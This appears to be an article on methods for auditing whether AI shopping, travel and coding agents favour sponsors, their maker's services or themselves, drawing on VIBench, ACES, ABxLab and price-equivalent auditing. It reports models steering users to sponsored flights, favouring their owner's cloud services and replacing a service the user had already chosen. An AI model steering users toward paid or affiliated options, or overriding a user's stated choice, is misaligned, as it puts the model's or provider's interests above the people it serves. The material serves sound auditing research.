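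The wording of the requests may explain part of that. Autopilotbrand asked the assistant "what is the best queen mattress?" but searched for "queen mattress". Someone who asks for the best may want higher quality than someone who types the name of a product. All the requests also came from one US account, and Amazon personalises the assistant's answers. We can't tell from these figures whether Amazon's assistants have moved further from its search rankings since 2022, because the country, wording and measure of overlap all differ.

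Sponsored listings made up 21% of the results on the search pages, but only 14% of the recommended products had a sponsored listing there. Only 2.4% of the recommendations were for advertised products that didn't also appear in the unpaid results. This suggests that advertising on the search page did not get products recommended, at least for this account.

Amazon's own products need a separate check that compares their share of recommendations with their share of suitable products. PPC Land cites another commercial sample, from Amalytix, in which the Amazon Basics brand made up 0.6% of the assistant's recommendations, and concludes that the data don't support claims of favouritism. But when Dash and colleagues collected 5,352 battery products from Amazon for earlier research, only 17 of them, or 0.3%, were Amazon's own brands. If that were the share of suitable products, 0.6% of recommendations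 would be twice a fair share, though one category from several years ago can't serve as a benchmark for the newer sample.

An independent study from a centre at Columbia Law School has also examined Alexa for Shopping, but it deals with "Made in USA" claims (described in Callahan, 2026). Repeating the 2022 audit would require identical wording for both requests, several accounts, and a record of who makes and sells each product.

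Generated answers often differ widely from ranked lists outside shopping too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a finding that 53% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews were outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the top 100. Google says that the overviews rely on its main ranking systems, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) finds that the overviews link to different kinds of source. For shopping searches, user-generated content made up 26% of the links in overviews and 54% of those on the first page of results. A system that tends to select professional reviews over forum posts will depart from the list even if no one benefits commercially.

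### Asking the agent for a list

Some agents have no search page of their own to compare the pick with. An auditor could ask such an agent to list the options before it chooses, but that request can change the choice.

Maier and colleagues tested this with sponsored flights. The assistant's hidden instructions said that the booking site had sponsorship deals with three airlines. The user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the assistant could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 replies. When the user also asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

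The table may not be why the added sentence worked. That sentence also told the assistant to "pick the cheapest acceptable one", which rules out a flight that costs twice as much. Another version of the request worked almost as well without asking for a table. It gave a similar price rule and told the assistant not to discuss sponsorship.

| Instruction about price | No table requested | Table requested |
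|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | Not tested |
| Choose the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The price rule could account for nearly all of the drop. To measure the effect of a table alone, an auditor would have to test the missing combination, in which the user asks for a neutral table and then for a recommendation, without saying how to choose.

An auditor can't treat the table as the ranking behind the ordinary pick. Across the 1,000 pairs of replies, asking for a table and the cheapest flight removed 465 sponsored recommendations and added six. If the tables had shown a ranking the models were already using, the picks should have stayed the same. An auditor who collected only the tables would have concluded that these models almost never favour sponsors, while users who made the ordinary request were getting the sponsored flight nearly half the time.

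A language model may pick one option without having a complete ranking of them all. It writes its answer piece by piece, so if it writes a table of prices first, it bases its recommendation partly on that table. If the auditor asks for alternatives after the pick, the model may choose ones that make its pick look sensible. The auditor should therefore ask for the list in a new session and keep those answers separate from the ordinary picks.

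Lists from an agent can also leave options out. Maier and colleagues supplied only two flights, so they could easily check whether a table was complete. In a real shop, the agent also selects which products to include, and its selection can change between answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that for 27% to 40% of their questions, depending on the service, some of the three repeats called a product the best and others did not. An auditor can still combine the lists from many repeats to find candidates for the choice set, then check their prices and availability elsewhere.

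The gap between the two kinds of request is also useful evidence. The models in the flight test could clearly find and recommend the cheaper flight, so misreading the prices does not explain their sponsored picks. If the travel assistant named the partner chain in 35% of its ordinary answers and in 22% of those that began with a table, the auditor would know that it could find and recommend other hotels. But travellers who simply asked for a hotel would still get the partner chain 35% of the time.

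## Testing whether an agent favours its own provider

A company's search page can have the same bias as its assistant, so an auditor may instead compare the assistant with unaffiliated agents from other companies, called *controls*. The auditor gives every agent the same requests, then subtracts the rate at which the controls choose the supplier from the rate at which the audited assistant does. In the hotel example, the difference was 11 percentage points.

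Most research of this kind deals with generated code, which suits the method. Several large companies sell both a language model and the cloud services that a program might need, such as file storage or translation. These services are often close substitutes, and the code usually shows which one the agent picked.

### Early studies of concentration

An early check, in an appendix to *LLM Whisperer* (2024), a paper about manipulating models' recommendations, compared how often models from Google, Meta and OpenAI recommended brands belonging to Google, Meta and Microsoft. It found no bias towards the parent company. When asked to recommend a language model, Google's Gemma named a Google model 2.56% of the time, while Meta's Llama models named one at least 7.84% of the time.

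Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, worked on a much larger scale. They asked seven models to write code for 30 kinds of task, each with at least five possible services, and repeated every request 20 times. For each kind of task they calculated the Gini index, a common measure of inequality:

$$G=\frac{2\,(x_1+2x_2+\dots+n\,x_n)}{n\,(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of providers and *xᵢ* is the number of answers that use provider *i*, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 if the model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses the same one out of many. The median index was 0.80.

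A high index doesn't show that a model favours its owner. For speech recognition, 98.6% of the answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service, although DeepSeek is a separate company. If a model uses one provider in 80 of 100 answers and four others in five each, the index is 0.6 whether the popular provider owns the model or competes with its owner.

Zhang and colleagues found some hints of an ownership effect. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered services for 15 of the tasks, and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash preferred Google in eight of them. Most of the other models preferred Amazon, but Meta's Llama also leaned towards Google.

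Models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. When a researcher asked Gemini to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a speech tool, Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. Models made such replacements in 2.0% of about 571,000 answers to requests that included code. A replacement is better evidence of steering than an ordinary pick because the user had already stated a preference. But Google was the most common replacement across all seven models combined, so ownership can't be the whole explanation.

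### How VIBench accounts for ownership

VIBench, which Catal and colleagues released in May 2026, adds the missing controls. It has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, logging users in and sending messages between programs. Several providers offer a documented service for each scenario, and each scenario contains four small tasks. The researchers presented each task as a plain instruction, as code with gaps to fill, and as an instruction with a list of suitable services in rotating order. They collected five outputs per prompt, or 15,600 in total.

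Ten of the 13 models came from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, each of which has a tie to one of the providers. The researchers grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, whose Azure cloud sells OpenAI's models. The other three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok-4.1 Fast, were controls. Software identified the provider from the libraries, web addresses and service names in the code, and the researchers checked its results against human labels. The software couldn't identify a provider in 3% of these outputs, which the researchers counted as no pick.

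For model *m* in scenario *s*, the gap is

$$\delta_{m,s}=\hat p_{m,s}-\hat p_{\text{ctrl},s}$$

The first rate is how often the model picks its own provider, and the second is the average rate at which the three controls pick that same provider. The overall score is a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{VIB}_m=\sum_s w_{m,s}\,\delta_{m,s}$$

The weight *w* is the scenario's share of the model's outputs. Suppose a model writes 60 pieces of code for file storage and uses its owner's service in 50% of them, while three controls use it in 20%, 30% and 40%. The controls average 30%, so the gap is 20 points. The model also writes 40 pieces for translation and uses its owner's service in 35% of them, against the controls' average of 45%, so the gap is −10 points. The overall score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10), or 8 points.

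Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest real gap in this test. It chose Google in 47.0% of outputs, 18.8 percentage points more than the controls' average of 28.2% (32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%).

### Six positive results, two nulls and two negatives

The table gives each model's gap in percentage points. "Single answers" are the 15,600 outputs described above. In the multi-step test, the model wrote a whole program.

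| Model | Provider | Single answers | Multi-step work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
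| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

Every provider has at least one model that significantly favours it, but Google and Amazon each also have a model that avoids its own provider in single answers. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon in 11.8% of its outputs and Google in 44.7%. A company-wide policy of promoting its own cloud would probably not produce results in opposite directions, so they fit better with differences in how the companies trained each model.

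Granite 4.0 H Small's gap is only 2.9 points, but the model picked IBM in 3.2% of outputs, compared with 0.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4's combined result for OpenAI and Microsoft is near zero because it chose OpenAI's own services 3.6 points more often than the controls did and Microsoft's Azure services 3.2 points less often. An auditor who treats two partners as one company can therefore miss favouritism towards one of them.

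### From one answer to a whole program

Coding agents often write several files in a row and can run the code between steps. In VIBench's multi-step test, each agent had to write a program of ten files. Four core files matched the small tasks from the first test, two contained helper code, and four did unrelated jobs. For example, a program for sending messages also needed a file that translated them. Seven affiliated models and the three controls completed 2,000 runs in total.

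All seven affiliated models favoured their own provider in the core files. This preference was significantly stronger than in single answers for every model except Granite. However, the single-answer scores include prompts with gaps to fill, which the multi-step test left out. The pattern is less uniform when only matching prompts are compared.

| Model | Prompt | Single answers | Multi-step work |
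|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No services listed | +30.9 | +39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Services listed | −3.5 | +39.1 |
| Nova Pro | No services listed | +4.9 | +51.0 |
| Nova Pro | Services listed | +16.8 | +10.6 |

A list of alternatives removed Gemini's favouritism in single answers but had no effect on it in multi-step work. Without a list, Nova Pro's gap was much larger in multi-step work than in single answers, but with a list it was slightly smaller. An auditor who tested Nova Pro in only one format could report a gap anywhere from 5 to 51 points, depending on the format.

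The software that runs the model can also affect the gap. Catal and colleagues ran most multi-step tests in OpenCode, an open-source program that works with models from any company. When they repeated these tests with OpenAI's agent software, Nova Pro's gap without a list fell from 51.0 to 26.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall gap barely changed.

Seeing all ten tasks in advance doesn't explain the increase. When Nova Pro wrote the whole program in one reply, it used Amazon in 23% of the core files, compared with 70% when it worked in steps. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.4 Mini (38% compared with 44%).

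### How an early choice persists

A model that uses its owner's service in the first core file often does so again in the unrelated files. Catal and colleagues call the rate at which this happens "persistence". It was 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 66.1% for Nova Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 77.8%, but that figure comes from only nine runs.

In one case, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all used Amazon's service for an application's logs. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four unrelated files, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other providers. A developer who chose Amazon for logs might still want a different company for translation.

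Some persistence is normal, because using one supplier throughout can simplify a program. On tasks where Gemini 2.5 Flash and all the controls had started with Google, Flash stayed with Google in 92% of the unrelated files, compared with 45% for the controls. Of the five affiliated models with enough data, four persisted 30 to 47 percentage points more than the controls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted only two points more.

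Even a large difference doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model with a strong preference for Google might choose it every time. To separate these explanations, the researchers supplied the first file themselves and had three models continue programs that already used Google, Amazon or Microsoft–OpenAI. The models kept the supplied provider in 78% of the unrelated files when it was their own and in 50% when it was a competitor. When they switched away from a competitor, they moved to their own provider about 75% of the time. The models therefore seem to favour both the provider already in use and their own.

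The same could happen with a travel assistant that books a partner's flight and then chooses a hotel, a transfer and insurance. An auditor who tests each request separately would miss any effect of the first booking on the later choices.

### Models that recommend themselves

People also ask AI models which AI model to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own companies' products and their competitors' for tasks such as coding and mathematics. They then compared the rankings with the products' scores on standard tests. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models favoured their own company the most.

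An average shift of 0.2 positions would be serious if it came mainly from products moving from second place to first, because someone who asks for a single recommendation would then get a different one. It would hardly matter for products near the bottom of the list. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so an audit of single picks should report first places separately.

Coding agents can show much stronger self-preference. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked three of them which company's language model to build into an app. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, recommended Anthropic in all 60 of its answers. In English, the agents from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai recommended Anthropic in 57% and 19% of answers. Claude Code's rate was 62 points above the average of these two controls. Ong and Vikati's company tracks such recommendations for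 vendors, so it benefits if vendors worry about them.

The two Chinese agents never recommended their own makers when asked in English, but did so in 57% and 48% of answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. All the requests came from US internet addresses, so only the language had changed. The explanation from Moonshot's agent was that some Chinese services were easier to reach and pay for from inside China, which is a good reason if the user is there. An auditor who tested only one language could have reported either no self-promotion or a lot of it.

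Each model also ran in its maker's own software, with hidden instructions. Ong and Vikati note that their results therefore describe the finished products, and that testing the models alone would require running them all in the same neutral software. VIBench did this, but its results leave out any effect that Anthropic's instructions have for developers who use Claude Code.

### Other explanations for the gap

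These models were not assigned to companies at random, so an affiliated model may differ from the controls in ways unrelated to the affiliation. One way to check is to look for gaps where the model has no tie to the provider. The next table uses VIBench's raw rates to compare the largest gap for each provider's own models with the largest gap for an affiliated model from another company.

| Test | Provider | Own model | Another company's model |
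|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, +18.8 | Nova-2 Lite, +16.5 |
| Single answers | Amazon | Nova Pro, +12.2 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, +2.8 |
| Single answers | Microsoft/OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini, +7.9 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, +0.5 |
| Multi-step work | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, +39.2 | GPT-5.4, −9.7 |
| Multi-step work | Amazon | Nova Pro, +30.8 | GPT-5.4 Mini, −3.1 |
| Multi-step work | Microsoft/OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini, +18.2 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, +7.1 |

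The 18.8-point gap looks much less remarkable given that an Amazon model favoured Google by 16.5 points. The multi-step gaps for Google and Amazon are far more convincing, because no affiliated model from another company chose either provider more often than the controls did. But GPT-5.4's multi-step gap of 6.9 points is about the same as Qwen's for the same provider, so it's weak evidence of an ownership effect. A hotel auditor could run the same check with other chains. If the travel assistant also names two unconnected chains about ten points more often than the controls do, an 11-point gap for its partner is weak evidence that it favours that partner because of their relationship.

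The choice of controls also affects the results. Catal and colleagues used three controls, and the single-answer gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 13.3 to 28.1 points depending on which ones they included. With Grok as the only control, the negative result for Gemini 2.5 Pro became positive. All the significant positive results stayed positive with every combination, but three controls are a small sample of unaffiliated models.

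Control models can also favour their own providers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to news of controversies at their own company and at others. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the most extreme favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. That has no direct bearing on file storage, but one VIBench scenario calls for a hosted language model, which xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek also sell. If the controls chose their own services there, they would choose Google less often, which would make Gemini's gap look larger. If their rate of choosing Google fell by 30 points in that scenario, the overall gap would grow by 1.5 points, too little to explain the largest results. A control with an unnoticed tie to Google would make the gap look smaller.

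Shared training data can also hide favouritism. If a control model was trained on an affiliated model's answers, it may have picked up the same preferences, which would shrink the gap between the two models' choices. Ong and Vikati looked for this in 48 cases where Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had consistently chosen different tools. Moonshot's model agreed with Claude Code 22 times and with Codex 18 times, so they found no sign that it had copied Claude's preferences in particular. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence.

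The most plausible innocent explanation for an agent favouring its own provider is that the model is more familiar with that provider's services. A company's training data may contain more examples of its own services, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for Gemini. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models strongly preferred certain brands when products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared when the products differed in quality. VIBench deliberately uses services that are close substitutes, so what a model has learned about each brand could easily determine which one it chooses.

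If familiarity were the only cause, giving the model documentation for every option should reduce the gap. It did for Gemini 2.5 Flash's single answers, but the gap for Granite 4.0 H Small rose from 0.5 points with a plain instruction to 7.3 with the documented list, and the gap for Qwen3 Coder Flash rose from zero to 9.2. Those two models rarely used their owners' services until they saw them on a list, which suggests that recognising the owner's name may also matter.

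An agent that picks its provider's services because it knows them well may still be steering users, since steering need not be intentional. Familiarity would be a good reason for the choice if the model made fewer mistakes with services it knew well, but VIBench measures which services the code uses, not how well the code works. Catal and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the model intended to favour a service or that its choice was worse.

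Researchers can't randomly assign a model's owner, but they can tell the model that a different company made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked chatbots to match company and model names with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name over Gemini's on the ChatGPT website but showed no preference through the API, where it often didn't identify itself correctly. When the researchers added an instruction to the API version saying that it was ChatGPT, 98% of its word choices favoured OpenAI over Google, compared with only 10% when they told it that it was Gemini.

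The effect was smaller in practical decisions. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated security software that ran on GPT 0.12 points higher than software that ran on Gemini; when told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT software 0.28 points lower. Across all such tests, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 cases. An API audit that doesn't tell the model its identity could therefore miss some of the favouritism that users of the consumer app encounter.

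Pinkowish's *LLMs Play Favorites* describes a version of this experiment for single picks. A model receives four proposals that are identical except for the vendor's name, in rotating order, and has to recommend one. Its instructions name one of the four vendors as its creator, which is usually false. If the model picks OpenAI more often when the instructions name OpenAI, the difference can't come from the quality of the proposals. As with randomly assigned sponsorship, this measures only the effect of telling the model who created it. The experiment also requires control of the instructions, which an auditor has through an API but not in a consumer app.

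## Altering the options to see what moves the pick

Giving a model four identical proposals with different vendor names is a small version of a more general experiment. The auditor writes the whole choice set, assigns a feature to a randomly chosen option, and counts how often the agent picks that option. The feature can be a place in the list, a higher price, a seller's name, a sponsorship label or a line of sales text. As with randomly assigned sponsorship, differences in quality can't explain any extra picks. The method loses some realism because the auditor invents the options and usually the agent's instructions too.

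### Two hotels in four arrangements

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the words "partner hotel" affect an agent's pick. The auditor invents two hotels, the Alder and the Birch, with the same price and rating and very similar descriptions. If the Alder always has the label and always comes first, the agent may be picking it for its label, its name or its position. *Counterbalancing* separates these effects by using all four arrangements of label and order equally often. The table shows how often three simple kinds of agent would pick the labelled hotel.

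| Listed first | Listed second | Always takes the first hotel | Picks at random | Follows the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (labelled) | Birch | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Birch | Alder (labelled) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Birch (labelled) | Alder | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Alder | Birch (labelled) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The auditor should report the rate for each position as well as the average, because the averages alone would make the first two agents look indifferent. The agent that always takes the first hotel has a rate of 100% in the first position and 0% in the second, while the one that picks at random has a rate of 50% in both. The first agent has a very strong preference for whatever comes first, so the experiment can't show whether the label would affect its choice if position didn't decide it.

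Some language models favor the first option they are shown. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines. Llama-3.1-8B took the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models. GPT-4o took the first product in 56% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the sales text gave it little reason to prefer either.

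Raising the labelled hotel's price also distinguishes the two agents. An agent that has no preference between equal hotels but responds to price will stop picking the labelled hotel once it costs more, while an agent that always takes the first hotel will still pick the labelled one 50% of the time, whatever the price.

A list of ten hotels has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the auditor can't test them all. The auditor can instead shuffle the list at random before each request, or rotate it so that in ten runs each hotel appears once in every position. Rotation needs fewer runs, but each hotel nearly always keeps the same neighbours, which matters if an agent compares a hotel mainly with the one above it.

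### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* applies this method to a mock shop called ACES. In the October 2025 version, the shop shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four, and an agent looks at a screenshot and buys one. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product types, such as staplers and washing machines. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added tags reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining".

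To separate the effects of all these changes, they fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product *j* a score *Uⱼ*, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent buys the product is then

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score, which made it about 2.8 (*e*^1.045) times as likely to be picked as an identical product directly below it. The next table shows where each model's picks would fall if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published coefficients. A model without position effects would make 50% of its picks from the top row and 25% from each column.

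| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| First column | 15% | 51% | 22% |
| Second column | 35% | 17% | 14% |
| Third column | 30% | 16% | 34% |
| Fourth column | 20% | 16% | 29% |

GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time, about three times the 12.5% expected if position made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in that spot slightly less often than average. A travel company could therefore favour its partner without instructing the agent to, by putting the partner's hotels in the right place in the list it passes to the agent. It might also do this by accident.

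These position effects were hard to remove. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and strong effects remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain data file. The effects could also change when a model was updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

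A model's reasoning effort setting may matter more than which model it is. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort settings. An outside auditor often can't see which setting a consumer product uses, so a position effect measured through an API may not carry over to the app.

ACES also tests basic competence by making one listing slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones and checking whether the agent buys it. With a discount of 1%, GPT-4o failed more than 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. Failures were less common with newer models and larger discounts. If an agent chooses a partner's room at €141 over an identical one at €140, the auditor should first find out how often it makes the same mistake when neither room belongs to a partner.

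### The sponsored tag and the sponsored slot

All else equal, the three models in ACES bought a product less often when it had a "Sponsored" tag and more often when it had an endorsement. *CAVEAT* (2026) seems to find the opposite for sponsorship. In its mock shop, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of that product from 0 to 48 out of 60. With sponsored placement alone, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting bought the best product 63.3% of the time, down from 100%.

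The two results are compatible because ACES assigned the tag and the position separately, while a sponsored slot in CAVEAT has a label and is near the top of the page. A good position could easily outweigh a label that makes the agent less likely to pick a product. CAVEAT's version is closer to how shops sell advertising, so it is the better guide to what a user would end up buying. But an auditor who wants to know why the agent bought the worse product has to vary the position and the label independently.

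### Product pairs and sales lines

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website and rewrites pages before the agent reads them. They used it to test 17 models on a test shop in more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add one product to the basket. The researchers put one of ten sentences under the first product's title, the second's, or neither. The sentences included "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

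The experiment used three sets of 50 product pairs. Products in the original set had similar but not equal ratings and prices. The second set matched the ratings, and the third also matched the prices. The table gives the average effect of the added sentence in percentage points.

| Model | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +30.7 | +34.4 | +62.1 |
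| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | +43.8 | +55.9 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +21.7 | +53.3 |
| o3 | +7.7 | +18.7 | +48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The sentence mattered most when nothing else distinguished the products. For o3, its effect was six times as large between equal products as between the original pairs, where the model could go by ratings and prices. An auditor who tests only identical options will tend to find effects much larger than those in a real shop. Identical options are useful for finding out whether a feature has any effect, but to estimate how many users it affects, the auditor should repeat the test with options that differ as much as real ones do.

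Comparisons with people also depend on the model. Cherep and colleagues had 30 people choose between the original pairs, and the sentence moved their choices by 9.9 points. They conclude that agents are far more susceptible than humans. This holds for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but on these pairs GPT-5 reacted only slightly more than people did, and o3 slightly less.

GPT-4.1 Nano appears immune to sales talk because it almost always picks the product it viewed first. It chose that product about 90 percentage points more often than the other one, which left almost no room for sales talk to change the pick. When ratings were equal, most of the other models favoured the product they had viewed second, so auditors can't correct for position by assuming that being first is an advantage.

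A short statement about the user could change the results almost completely. When the instructions said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect in the six models tested. When the instructions said that the user valued these endorsements highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating.

### Swapping the name on a listing

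An auditor can also change the name of the seller or of the website where the agent found an offer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. The models searched the real web, received up to ten results at a time and selected one or more.

The researchers repeated each list in every rotation. Another model, which couldn't see the websites' names, judged which results met the same requirements, and the researchers then compared those results across websites. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in each of the three areas, and they mostly agreed on which. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

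Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, models typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they chose the worse result 2% of the time. When the model neither clearly preferred nor avoided either site, the figure was 19%.

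The gap between 68% and 2% probably overstates the effect of the name alone. Results from a preferred site may also have clearer descriptions or more useful details, which a count of requirements misses. The researchers therefore kept the text of two equally suitable results fixed and swapped only the names of their sites. The preferred site's name raised a result's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points for products. For accommodation, the increase ranged from 2.5 to 24 points and was not statistically significant for three of the 12 models. An audit of hotel recommendations will probably find that names matter, but less than the shopping results suggest.

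Missing facts made the preference stronger. When users asked for a product below a certain price and the search results gave no prices, models sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both results reduced the preferred shop's share by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. Telling a model that price was unrelated to the website had almost no effect. If an auditor's invented listings leave out something the user asked about, such as noise, the test will partly measure what the model assumes about each chain.

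A model can acquire such a preference without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from invented shops, always rewarding the choice of the better product. When the better product carried one shop's name in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. A travel assistant trained on years of bookings that satisfied customers of its partner chain could learn to favour the chain's name in the same way.

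### Raising the price until the agent gives up

Choice rates have a ceiling. If two sales lines each win 100% of the time between equal products, an auditor can't tell which is stronger. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each line in money. Their method, *price-equivalent auditing*, works as follows:

1. Create two products that match on price, rating and specifications, and add the sales line to one of them.
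2. Use the four arrangements equally often, and record how often the agent picks the product with the line.
3. Raise that product's price in steps and repeat. Buecheler and colleagues used premiums of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%.
4. Find the premium at which the agent picks the product half the time.

That premium is the line's *price-equivalent*, or *PE*. In symbols,

$$PE=\inf\{\,g : S(g)\le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

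*S(g)* is the share of picks, averaged over the four arrangements, that go to the product with the line when it costs *g* more than the other. The formula gives the smallest premium *g* at which that share is half or less.

The share rarely hits 50% at exactly one of the tested prices, so the auditor draws a straight line between the two nearest points. Suppose an agent picks a hotel labelled "partner" 62% of the time when it costs 8% more than the alternative, and 41% of the time when it costs 12% more. Then

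$$PE=8+\frac{0.62-0.50}{0.62-0.41}\times(12-8)\approx 10.3$$

The label affects the agent's pick as much as a price cut of about 10.3%. For a room that costs €140 a night, that equals a discount of about €14, though the guest still pays the full price.

Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials with seven models. They tested each line on each model in 1,152 trials, with 24 repeats of every combination of six product pairs and eight prices. The table shows four of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

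| Line added to the product | Picked at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal price, GPT-4o picked a product about as often with a pointless remark about a serial number as with a claim of 10,000 customers, but the rates differed once the product cost slightly more. In six of the tests, it picked the product at least 95% of the time at equal price, yet the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates can even rank two lines in the wrong order. GPT-4o picked the product less often with the line about buyers who keep it than with the line about low stock, but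 the effect of the line about keeping it withstood a price difference about fourteen times as large.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that the agent isn't very sensitive to price. In a simple version of the method, the price-equivalent is *δ*/*λ*, where *δ* is the effect of the sales line on the agent's choice and *λ* is the agent's sensitivity to price. An expert's recommendation had a price-equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o and only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, although it swayed both models when prices were equal. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's low figure to its strong reaction to price. Amazon's Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. Most sales lines had a price-equivalent below 4% for Nova Micro, but with the line about buyers who keep the product, it still chose that product at more than double the price. Buecheler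 and colleagues attribute this to its weak reaction to price. The auditor therefore needs a second price test with no sales line, and shouldn't use price-equivalents alone to rank agents by how easily sellers can influence them.

The figures are also less precise than you might expect from 113,472 trials, because each result depends on only six product pairs. For the line about 10,000 customers, the estimates for single pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rewording the question changed the strongest effects by up to eight points. With this much variation, a difference between 13% and 15% means little, though one between 2% and 13% is solid.

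Buecheler and colleagues tested sales lines and position, not commercial ties, but an auditor could use the same steps to test a partner's name or a sponsorship label. A result such as "the agent will recommend a partner's room even if it costs 10% more" would be easier to explain to a regulator than a choice rate, because it describes a cost to the guest, at least if the guest follows the recommendation.

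### Telling the agent about a sponsor

In all these experiments, the agent read about the seller, the label or the sales line on the page. The company that runs an agent can also tell it directly that somebody is paying. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models from seven families. This is the flight study whose results Maier and colleagues later tried to reproduce.

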